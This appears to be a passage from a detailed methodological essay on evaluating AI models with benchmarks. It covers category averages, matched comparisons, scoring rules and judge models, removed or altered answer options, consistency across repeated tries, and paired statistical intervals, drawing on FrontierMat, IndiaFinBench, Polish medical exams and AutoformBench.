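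Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than it does in humans. He still recommends starting from the human theory, partly because people who hear that a model can reason will understand the word in its human sense. This is a good argument for using the theory to decide what to test, but not for assuming that the results will match it. The possible difference between models and humans is probably less of a problem for specialised benchmarks, because their makers can base many of the expected relations on the work itself. For example, some fault diagnoses depend on the relay settings, whether a person or a model makes the diagnosis.

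### Harder categories are not necessarily separate abilities

A low average score in one category does not establish a distinct weakness, but readers may take it as a sign of one, and category averages are easier to produce than any of these analyses. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, shows why this reading is mistaken. It contains 820 problems that each require several kinds of thinking. In one, the model is given a letter dated 1955 and asked which building hosted the meeting it describes. The model should notice that the letterhead has a ZIP code, which did not exist until 1963.

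The team estimated the difficulty of every problem from the results of 53 test configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. Problems in the quantitative, logical, spatial and world-knowledge categories tended to be hard, and those about following constraints easy. But a configuration's ability in one category was typically within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability, on a scale where the configurations spanned about three units. The quantitative problems, for example, ranked the models in much the same order as the other problems did.

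The team's explanation is that a typical problem draws on several abilities at once. This overlap also distorts the category averages, because each problem has only one main category. Hard problems that combined constraints with calculation or logic usually went under calculation or logic, which left the easier ones under constraints.

The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence that the categories differ. Moving from a low to a medium reasoning setting raised ability by an average of 0.42 units on spatial problems but 0.17 on constraints. If the two categories measured exactly the same thing, the gains should have been about equal.

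### A misleading breakdown: FrontierMat's scale labels

FrontierMat, the materials science benchmark built from recent experiments, labels each problem by the physical scale of the mechanism that determines the answer:

| Label | The answer depends on | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Atoms, crystal lattices, defects or local chemistry | 88 |
| Meso | Grains, phases, fibres, particles or pores | 24 |
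| Macro | A whole specimen, component or device | 88 |
| Cross-scale | A mechanism that links one level to another | 130 |

A cross-scale problem might ask how clamping and temperature affect the fatigue life of a joint, which requires working out how damage builds up around the edge of a hole. If two labels seem plausible, annotators identify the mechanism that separates the correct option from the most tempting wrong one and label the problem with that mechanism's level. Rewriting a wrong option could therefore change a problem's label.

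Cross-scale problems appear easier than single-scale ones in the raw scores, although Chen, Huang and colleagues expected linking scales to be difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the best general-purpose model they tested, scored 66.3% on cross-scale problems and 45.5% on single-scale ones.

The two groups differ in more than scale. Cross-scale problems more often have a single correct option. Problems with several correct options are much harder to score on, because choosing even one wrong option earns nothing and choosing only some of the correct ones earns half a mark. The published averages imply that the five general-purpose models scored about 25% on the 202 problems with several correct options and more than 80% on the other 128. A small difference in the share of these problems can therefore outweigh any effect of scale. The groups also differ in source. Partner research groups contributed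 65 problems, all cross-scale, while the other 265 include both kinds, and all 202 problems with several correct options are among those 265.

Invented figures show how the mix can reverse a comparison:

| | One correct option | Several correct options | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-scale | 80% (70 problems) | 20% (30 problems) | 62% |
| Single-scale | 85% (30 problems) | 30% (70 problems) | 46.5% |

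Cross-scale problems are harder in both formats, but they have the higher overall score because more of them are in the easier format.

To remove this effect, Chen, Huang and colleagues made a matched comparison. They excluded the partner groups' problems, which had no single-scale counterparts from the same source. Within each answer format, they subtracted the single-scale score from the cross-scale score. They then averaged the differences, weighting each format by its number of cross-scale problems. The invented figures would give (70 × −5 + 30 × −10)/100, or −6.5 points. This average estimates how much harder cross-scale problems are than single-scale problems with the same mix of formats.

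For the real problems, the gap averaged −8.7 points across the five general-purpose models. It was widest for DeepSeek V4 Pro (11.3 points) and narrowest for GLM-5.3 (4.6). To check whether chance could explain it, the team shuffled the scale labels within each format 5,000 times. Only 0.8% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large in the same direction (one-sided p = 0.008).

The matched result is much more credible than the raw one, but it controls only for format and source. Electrical problems had the lowest matched scores of any subject area, at 19.4%, and 24 of the benchmark's 39 electrical problems are cross-scale. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that electrical problems are hard because they cross scales. Models may also score badly on cross-scale problems partly because many are electrical. Matching on subject as well would help settle this, but the 65 remaining cross-scale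 problems would average about five per combination of subject and format.

The gap does not show that linking scales is a separate ability either. The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on materials science, partly with methods aimed at cross-scale reasoning. Its score rose by 14.7 points on cross-scale problems and by 27.2 on micro ones. These are raw scores, so the mix of formats also affects them, and much of the training was on general materials literature. Still, the cross-scale label does not seem to identify an ability that training can easily improve separately from others.

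### What 24 items can support

FrontierMat's smallest category, meso, has 24 problems, so each is worth 4.2 percentage points. The standard error of a model's score in this category can reach 10.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points on either side of the score. Averaging over several models does little to reduce this error because they all answer the same 24 problems.

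The order of the categories therefore changes with the set of problems compared. In the raw results, the five general-purpose models averaged 38% on meso problems and 48% on micro ones. On the matched problems with several correct options, they averaged 32.7% on meso and 29.5% on micro. Neither difference exceeds the uncertainty in the meso score.

Results for single models are even easier to overinterpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52.3% on micro problems and 27.1% on meso ones, a gap of a little over two standard errors. With five models and several pairs of categories to compare, at least one gap of that size is likely to appear by chance, so this one is not good evidence of a specific weakness in understanding grains and fibres.

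Experts can still examine examples of errors from a category this small, and its problems contribute to the overall and single-scale scores. Ranking models on the category requires many more problems. It may need as many as 200 for a 10-point gap between two models to equal two standard errors, or fewer if the models tend to fail the same problems. Sharma and colleagues similarly declined to interpret ability estimates for physics, chemistry and engineering, which had between 18 and 26 questions each.

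Before publishing a category score, benchmark makers could split the category's items in half and check whether models' scores on one half predict their scores on the other better than their overall scores do. If not, the overall score is the better guide to how a model will do on new items in that category. FrontierMat has too little data for a useful check, because it covers seven models and each half would have 12 meso problems. So someone choosing a model for work on microstructure should probably give the model's overall score more weight than its meso score.

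## Controlled changes to questions, answer options and scoring rules

FrontierMat's matched comparison uses different problems, so unmeasured differences between them could still explain the gap in scores. Researchers can avoid this by changing one feature of an item and giving both versions to the same model. Changing a feature unrelated to the competence being tested, such as the order of the answer options, should leave the score about the same. Removing an essential feature, such as the image in a question about an X-ray, should lower the score to the level of guessing.

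*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested the effect of shuffling the answer options on 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% with either order. GPT-5.5 rose from 94% to 98% with the options shuffled, as four wrong answers became right and none became wrong. Chance could explain this rise. The McNemar test, which uses only the items whose result changed, gives a one in eight probability that all four would change in the same direction if both directions were equally likely (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). Earlier studies had found that models favoured particular option letters. This weakness now seems small in leading models, which is a good reason to repeat older experiments before relying on them.

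### The same answers under two scoring rules

Pall changed the scoring rule on IndiaFinBench, the benchmark for Indian financial regulation, while keeping the questions and answers the same. A specialist wrote the benchmark's 406 items from 34 documents issued by India's securities regulator and central bank. Each item supplies the relevant text and asks the model to interpret a rule (174 items), calculate a figure (92), work out dates or the order of events (78), or decide whether two passages contradict each other (62). A second person answered 180 items without seeing the key and agreed with it on 86.1% of them.

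Strict text matching accepted an answer if its wording was close enough to the key or if it contained exactly the same numbers. The other rule used a judge model, Microsoft's small language model phi4-mini, which compared each answer with the key and marked it right or wrong. Both rules used yes/no matching for contradiction items.

Strict scores for the 12 models ranged from 75.1% to 89.7%, and judge scores from 87.2% to 94.8%. These five models show how the order changed (the ranks count every tied model, so some differ slightly from Pall's):

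| Model | Strict score | Rank | Judge score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 3 | 88.7% | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 5 | 93.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% | 7 (tied) |

The two rankings were not positively correlated (ρ = −0.27, p = 0.39). With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.7 to 0.4, so the rankings could be weakly related but are very unlikely to agree closely. Some of the differences in rank are probably due to chance, since nine of the judge scores are within 3.5 points of one another.

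Answer format explains some of the difference between the scoring rules. If the key says "fifty per cent", strict matching rejects "50%". The prompts also conflicted. The general instructions asked for only the answer, but the instructions for calculations asked for the steps. A model that showed its steps added numbers that were not in the key.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank changed most between the two scoring rules, from tenth to first. Excluding the contradiction items, the judge accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that strict matching had rejected. If an answer counts as right when either rule accepts it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill moves from last place under strict matching to joint first. Once Pall accounted for the task and the model, answer length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept.

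The models also had different output limits, from 200 to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no set limit. Pall reran the other 11 models with a limit of 512. Under strict matching, ten of their scores changed by 4.2 points or less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 10.6 points, enough to put it second of the 11, even though its limit had been cut from 2,048. Pall could not establish why. The scoring rule alone therefore can't explain the study's largest reversal, because rerunning DeepSeek-R1-Distill under the same rule changed its rank nearly as much.

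The better scoring rule depends on how the model's answers will be used. A company whose software extracts figures from them needs to know how often the format will cause a failure. If a compliance officer will read the answers, "50%" is as good as "fifty per cent".

### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models make mistakes too, and their instructions involve arbitrary choices. Pall's judge accepted numbers within 1% of the correct answer. Requiring an exact match instead moved GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, from sixth place to first.

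Pall chose phi4-mini partly because judges tend to favour models from their own family, and it shares no family with the 12 models. But it was not very accurate on difficult cases. Pall reviewed 174 answers on which phi4-mini and another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini on 43%. The 174 included ten DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that strict matching had rejected and phi4-mini had then accepted. Pall considered seven of the ten wrong. These ten answers are too few and too unusual to correct the 93.9% figure, but they suggest that it is too high.

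The most informative check in medicine is *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), in which medical experts and a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the same 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 (30%) and the judge accepted 270 (36%), with agreement of 0.65 as measured by kappa. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that the judge often missed nonexistent medical terms and errors in unnecessary detail. This leniency may not affect all models equally, because a model that writes more has more chances to make an error that the judge overlooks.

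Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report much better agreement. Their expert, a veterinarian with clinical training, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts by Claude Sonnet 5. However, the expert saw each verdict and the judge's reasons before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. It is a stronger test to have experts mark the answers without seeing the verdicts.

### Withholding the answer options

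Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions, so they needed a judge to grade the answers. Average accuracy across 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost between about 24 and 40 points. Two models specialised in medicine, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points).

Stronger models tended to lose fewer points without the answer options. The study included a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew in all six pairs.

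Guessing accounts for part of the overall fall. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. With the options, it would score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or 63.2%, which explains about 12 of the 31 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the fall to models recognising the right answer or eliminating implausible ones when they can see the options.

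Some questions also stop making sense without their answer options. One reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which has any number of correct answers. A dentist who gave a true statement about the tooth would be marked wrong unless it matched the key. Because the study removed the options from every question in the three collections, some of the 31 points come from defective questions like this one.

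Lasik and colleagues reduced this problem by writing rules to select questions that can stand alone. Even so, experts rejected the question itself as unclear or invalid in 167 of their 1,200 judgements.

Diagnostic questions are more suitable for testing without answer options, because "What does this patient have?" is a complete question. *ROUNDS* (2026) compared seven models with and without options on five sets of diagnostic cases, and removing the options lowered every model's accuracy on every set. On one set of skin conditions, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. On another set, GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8% and GPT-OSS-20B from 94.9% to 60.6%, which widened the gap between them from about 5 to 24 percentage points.

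### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Another experiment keeps the multiple-choice format but replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that picks the most familiar-looking option will answer incorrectly, while one that can tell that all the remaining options are wrong should still choose the right answer.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 68 MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Lasik and colleagues did it on a much larger scale as part of a benchmark of more than 38,000 Polish exam questions. The table shows results for five of their 21 models on the Polish final exam for medical graduates.

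| Study | Model | Original | Altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | −9 |
| | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | −16 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | −26 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | −34 |
| | GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | −37 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | −38 |
| Lasik and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% | −36 |
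| | Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 37.7% | −39 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4% | 12.6% | −66 |
| | MedGemma 27B | 75.7% | 10.2% | −65 |
| | MediPhi | 33.5% | 61.0% | +28 |

(The text of the paper by Bedi and colleagues assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently from its table, whose figures appear here.)

A model's original score poorly predicts how far its score will drop. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started with equal scores, but Gemini's fell almost four times as far. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models in that study trained to reason at length, fell least. The chance to reason may also explain why Llama 3.3 70B did so much worse in the Polish study, since Bedi and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, whereas Lasik and colleagues allowed only the answer. The Polish language is not the main cause, because Llama's score on the English version of the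 exam also fell, from 82.6% to 14.1%.

MediPhi gained 28 points because it chose "none" too often. When "none" is always correct, a model that overuses it scores higher, so an experiment should also include questions where "none" is wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added "none of the above" to 70 diagnostic cases and made it the right answer in 18. The model Laya chose it in 9 of those 18 cases but also in 32 of the other 52, so its 9 correct choices are weak evidence that it can notice when the correct diagnosis is missing from the options.

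The rheumatology cases also show that recent models still have this weakness. GPT-6 Luna chose "none" in 4 of the 18 cases, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it. With only 18 cases, GPT-6 Sol's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The instructions may also affect the results. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* explicitly invited models to decline when it removed either the correct option or the question's context, but GPT-5.5 still chose a wrong option 12% of the time under one change and 17% under the other.

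### Whether the altered question is harder for people

Replacing the correct option with "none" can make a question harder, even for a model that truly reasons. To choose "none", a test-taker has to rule out every other option rather than stop after recognising the right treatment. If a question asks for the best next step and the best one is missing, the second-best may also be defensible. Bedi and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on the altered questions because the clinical reasoning is the same. A clinician checked the 100 questions they altered, and only 68 made it into the test. Lasik and colleagues selected questions for alteration with text-matching rules, so their much larger set may contain many that a similar check would have excluded.

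Some changes are certain to make a question harder. In one type of Polish exam question, the options are combinations such as "statements 1, 3 and 4". Lasik and colleagues removed the combinations and asked models to list the true statements themselves. A blind guess has a one in five chance of being right on the original question, whereas the altered version has 31 possible answers if there are five statements. Qwen3.5-122B's score on these questions in the final medical exam fell from 84.0% to 62.8%, but doctors would probably do worse on the altered version too.

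Testing people on both versions would show how much of a model's drop comes from the altered questions being harder. Suppose that an alteration to the grid-protection questions lowers a model's score from 90% to 70% and engineers' scores from 85% to 75%. The added difficulty would then account for ten points of the model's drop, and only the other ten would suggest a weakness particular to the model. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Lasik and colleagues tested people on their altered questions, so the size of the drops does not measure how much of the original score was undeserved. The differences between models that answered the same altered questions are more informative.

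### Removing information the question needs

A good score is a warning sign when an experiment has removed something essential, such as the question. Models can sometimes choose the correct answer from the options alone. Lasik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shown only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 points.

Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct each hidden question from its answer options. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the weakest model on 9.3%. The models may have memorised these questions, or they may have inferred them, because four related diseases give strong hints about what was asked. The reconstructions that the judge accepted shared only about a fifth of the original wording, which looks more like inference than verbatim recall. Models averaged 81.0% on the questions they could not reconstruct,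 compared with 88.4% on the others, so familiarity probably accounts for only a small part of their scores.

*MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing would preserve much less. On four-option questions, a model that scores 60% with the images would score 25% by guessing, which is 42% of its original accuracy. The models often described an image that was not there and then reasoned from the description.

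Models may score well without images because the questions don't need them. To address this, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images, and without them most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which was the right response.

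Scores can also stay high because one answer is correct more often than the others. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used questions about whether particular findings were present in an X-ray. With no X-ray, Mistral-Small-4 kept 86% of its correct answers while saying "yes" only 1.6% of the time. Most of those correct answers were evidently "no", which a model can give without seeing the image. IndiaFinBench has the same problem in its contradiction items, where answering "no" every time would score 85.5%.

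### Changing the wording and the numbers

The instructions around a question can matter as much as the question. Lasik and colleagues compared an older prompt, which contained a sample answer, with a simpler one that also restricted the output to valid answers. With the new prompt, Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while the strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, changed by less than a point. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 2.4% to 78.5% on the English medical exam. Blind guessing would score 20%, so the 2.4% must reflect formatting failures rather than ignorance of medicine. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sample answer from that of the restriction because both changed at once.

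Rewording a question, as Jiang and Zhai did with their puzzles about people in a line, tests whether a model relies on particular phrasing. Changing the numbers tests whether it has memorised the answer. For example, the *NuclearQAv2* question about natural uranium could specify 3 kg of uranium-235 instead of 1 kg, which would change the answer from 200 kg to 600 kg. The calculation would be no harder, but a model that had only memorised "200" would fail.

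### Repeated tries and close variants: Humanity's First Exam

A model can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Google researchers used Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, to measure both this and sensitivity to small changes. The benchmark covers everyday tasks instead of a specialised field. One item asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

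*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. Because this selection is mildly adversarial, the results do not show how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a group only if the model answered all four variants correctly and consistently across repeated tries, the same models averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

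Occasional random errors could account for most or all of the fall from about 97% to 86%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. So the fall does not show that the variants themselves cause the best models to make errors. The fall still matters to anyone who needs a task done correctly every time.

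Weaker models' scores fall much further. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model scored at least 98.5% when given credit for what it could get right in four tries, but consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A domain benchmark whose scores are clustered near the maximum could use the same method to separate models again without harder questions. Its makers would have to write variants that experts in the field find equally easy. Otherwise, a low consistency score might only mean that one variant in each group was harder than the rest.

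## Comparing model tiers: when a score gap shows a capability gap

Suppose the frontier model A and the cheaper model B have each answered the 200 grid-protection questions once, with these results:

| Level | Questions | A | B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 96% | 94% | 2 | 0.43 |
| Medium | 60 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 0.89 |
| Hard | 40 | 60% | 25% | 35 | 1.50 |
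| All | 200 | 85.5% | 73.0% | 12.5 | 0.78 |

The overall gap of 12.5 points depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of an employer's questions were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, A would lead by 5.6 points (0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 35). With 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, it would lead by 22.4 points. A is ahead at every level, so it would lead under any mix, but its lead is four times as large under the second mix as under the first.

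Gaps in points also shrink near the ceiling, since a model can lead a score of 94% by at most 6 points. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no ceiling, and item response theory measures ability on the same scale. A's lead is more than 17 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones in points, but only about 3.5 times as large in log-odds. If A led by 0.89 log-odds at every difficulty level and B's scores stayed the same, A would lead by 3.4 points on easy questions, 15 on medium ones and 19.7 on hard ones. More than half of the 35-point gap on hard questions would therefore appear even if A had no special strength on them.

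### Whether chance could explain the gap

Both models answered the same questions, so only those that one got right and the other got wrong show which is better. Suppose A alone was right on 35 questions and B alone on 10. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of questions, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of 6.2 to 18.8 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, 4.6 to 20.4.

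Pairing can change whether a score gap shows that one model is better. AutoformBench (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark, has 341 tasks in which models write computer-checked proofs of results from advanced mathematics texts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201 tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 179, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Sol alone solved 28 and Gemini alone solved 6. The paired interval from these counts is 3.2 to 9.7 points. The unpaired interval is −1.0 to 13.9 points, which would leave open whether Sol was better. Readers can calculate paired intervals only if evaluators publish results for individual items or at least counts like these.

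On the 40 hard grid questions, suppose A alone was right on 16 and B alone on 2. The interval for the 35-point gap is then about 17 to 53 points. A is very likely better on such questions, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The evidence that A's advantage grows with difficulty is weaker. If the two models' mistakes on easy questions are unrelated, the increase in A's log-odds advantage from 0.43 to 1.50 has a standard error of about 0.8, so chance could explain it.

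### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

All these intervals treat the questions as a random sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls a model's accuracy on that larger set its generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is its accuracy on the fixed items in the benchmark.

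Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. Suppose model A gets the same 171 of 200 questions right on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is then 85.5%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 2.5 points, because a different 200 questions would have produced a different score. Repeated runs can remove the uncertainty caused by inconsistent answers, but not the uncertainty caused by the choice of questions.

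NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions similar to those in the benchmark. A claim that frontier models are better at grid protection requires a difference in generalized accuracy. Even that difference may not be enough, because those questions may not represent the field.

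Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are

θₘ + uᵢ

where θₘ is the model's ability and uᵢ is how easy the question is. This resembles the one-parameter version of item response theory, but the analysis explicitly treats the questions as random draws from a population and estimates how much that population varies. Every model's answers help to estimate each uᵢ, so the method can give narrower intervals than separate averages do. In tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracy estimates with less uncertainty. Its intervals are only as good as its extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty, although evaluators can check some of these against the data.

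The method also separates two reasons for the same score. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than results on the logic task. Evaluators can therefore measure the difference between consistent and unpredictable failure that the Princeton researchers stressed. A user might be able to compensate for unpredictable failures by asking a model several times.

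On GPQA-Diamond, the questions' estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the levels the question writers had assigned. The typical "expert" question was about as hard for the models as the typical "hard undergraduate" question. A larger gap between model tiers on the "expert" questions would therefore not show that the gap widens as questions get harder for models.

### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

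The grid example showed how the mix of questions changes a gap. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how large this effect can be. They place each item at a difficulty z between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). If Δ(z) is the gap between two models at difficulty z, the gap on the benchmark is the average of Δ over its items:

D_B = (1/n) Σ Δ(zᵢ)

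The gap that matters to a user, D_μ, is the average of Δ over a target distribution μ, such as the difficulty of the questions an employer actually has. They prove that

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one distribution into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. Moving an item a distance d changes the gap at that item by at most L × d, and averaging over all items gives the bound.

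If we place the grid benchmark's three levels at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 and assume that the gap changes steadily between them, its fastest change is 20 points over a third of the scale, so L is 60 points. Changing the mix from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50 moves 30% of the questions two-thirds of the way along the scale, so W = 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. The bound is therefore L × W = 12 points, and the actual change is 9.9 points (from 12.5 to 22.4). If the target gap is larger than the bound, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly. The target gap here is 22.4 points, so an employer with the harder mix could trust the ranking.

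The bound is hard to use for a particular pair of models, because calculating L requires knowing how their gap changes with difficulty. An evaluator who knows that can reweight the scores instead. The theory also assumes that only an item's difficulty matters. It treats equally hard questions on relay settings and fault diagnosis as interchangeable, although an employer may need only one of those skills.

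A second result is that repeated runs cannot reveal a difference between two models if they differ only at difficulties where the benchmark has no items. If they differ over a range wider than the largest empty stretch of the difficulty scale, at least one item must fall within that range, and enough runs will detect the difference. This is a worst-case result. A model that improves on questions of difficulty 0.6 will usually improve somewhat at 0.5 and 0.7 as well, so an empty stretch probably blurs a difference more often than it hides one completely.

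### What 25 benchmarks look like

Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, mostly from the answers of 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They then calculated how far each benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks, including MedQA at 0.157. The largest was 0.178, for a set of school science questions.

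Eight benchmarks had an empty stretch that covered at least a tenth of the scale. Six of these have 50 items or fewer, so some large gaps are unsurprising. If 30 items were drawn at random from an even distribution, the largest gap would average about 0.13. The largest gap in the 2026 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, which has 30 items, was slightly smaller, at 0.119. The gaps in the other two benchmarks, which have 164 and 250 items, are harder to attribute to a small number of items.

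An uneven spread of item difficulty is a fault only if an even spread would be better. Sun, Yu and colleagues justify an even spread as the default when nobody knows the right target. They suppose that the average gap between two models over the whole difficulty scale is known, but that the gap could be concentrated anywhere on the scale. Only an even spread is then guaranteed to show that average, because with any other spread the gap might be concentrated where the benchmark has few items.

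This argument is weaker than it looks because it defines the average gap by giving every part of the scale equal weight. If the known quantity were the average over an employer's questions, the same reasoning would support using the employer's distribution. What counts as "even" also depends on the scale, which runs from a benchmark's easiest item to its hardest, so a single extreme item can change the result. Suppose 199 grid questions were evenly spread over difficulties from −2 to 2, and the makers added one at 6. The 199 would then all lie in the lower half of the scale, and their distance from an even spread would rise from almost zero to about 0.25, more than for any of the 25 benchmarks. The fitting method makes such a case less likely by pulling extreme estimates towards the middle, but the default still depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

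Some practical evidence supports spreading item difficulty more evenly. The team removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks so that the remaining items were spread more evenly in difficulty, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, whereas removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, and the correlations for three others did not change. Evening out the difficulty therefore seems to help when a benchmark's ranking is unusual to begin with, and to make little difference otherwise.

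As with subfields, an even spread of test items helps show where two model tiers differ, but estimating how much the difference matters requires items in the proportions found in the field.

### Items that separate no models

Items that every model passes or every model fails do not help distinguish the models. On AutoformBench, all nine models solved 129 of the 341 tasks and none solved 59, which leaves 153 tasks that separate at least some of the models. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 211, a gap of 20.5 points. On the 153 tasks alone, the same 70-task lead would be a gap of 46 points (99% against 54%). Benchmark makers can therefore shrink or enlarge a gap between tiers by adding or removing tasks that all models solve or all models fail. This barely changes the evidence that one model is better, because the standard error shrinks or grows almost in proportion to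 the gap.

Astra was the only model to solve 66 of the tasks, so comparisons among the other eight models depend on at most 87 tasks. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one had solved. Arnal and colleagues also found little sign that particular models specialise in particular areas of mathematics. Stronger models mostly solve what weaker ones can and more, which supports grouping models into tiers better than an average score does.

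FrontierMat has proportionally even fewer items that separate models. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that all five general-purpose models answered 105 of its 330 problems exactly right and none did so on 129. On 81 of those 129, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. The models may share a misconception, since the benchmark's makers wrote the wrong options to be plausible, but agreement among strong models can also be a sign of a faulty answer key. The number of unsolved problems may therefore overstate how much room the benchmark has for better models. A second expert review could start with those 81.

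### Teacher exams and three access tiers

EDU 1.0 was designed to compare tiers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, collected 10,012 questions from exams for prospective teachers in the United States, China and India. They tested 36 model variants, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two, and grouped them by how a school system could get access to them:

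| Tier | Variants | Best model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 96.2 to 96.8 |
| Open-weight, over 200 billion parameters | 4 | Qwen3.5 397B | 94.4% | 94.0 to 94.8 |
| Open-weight, up to 50 billion parameters | 27 | Qwen3.6 27B | 92.2% | 91.7 to 92.6 |

Qwen3.6 27B can run on a single AI chip. The team concludes that proprietary models are no longer the only ones that perform strongly on these exams, and the scores support this. The order of the top three models is also unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be chosen.

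The gaps are less informative about the tiers as a whole. The five proprietary models ranged from 87.2% to 96.5%. Qwen3.5 397B, the best large open model, beat three of them, and Qwen3.6 27B beat two. The leader of the lowest tier was also the best of 27 variants, which gave that tier more chances to produce a high score.

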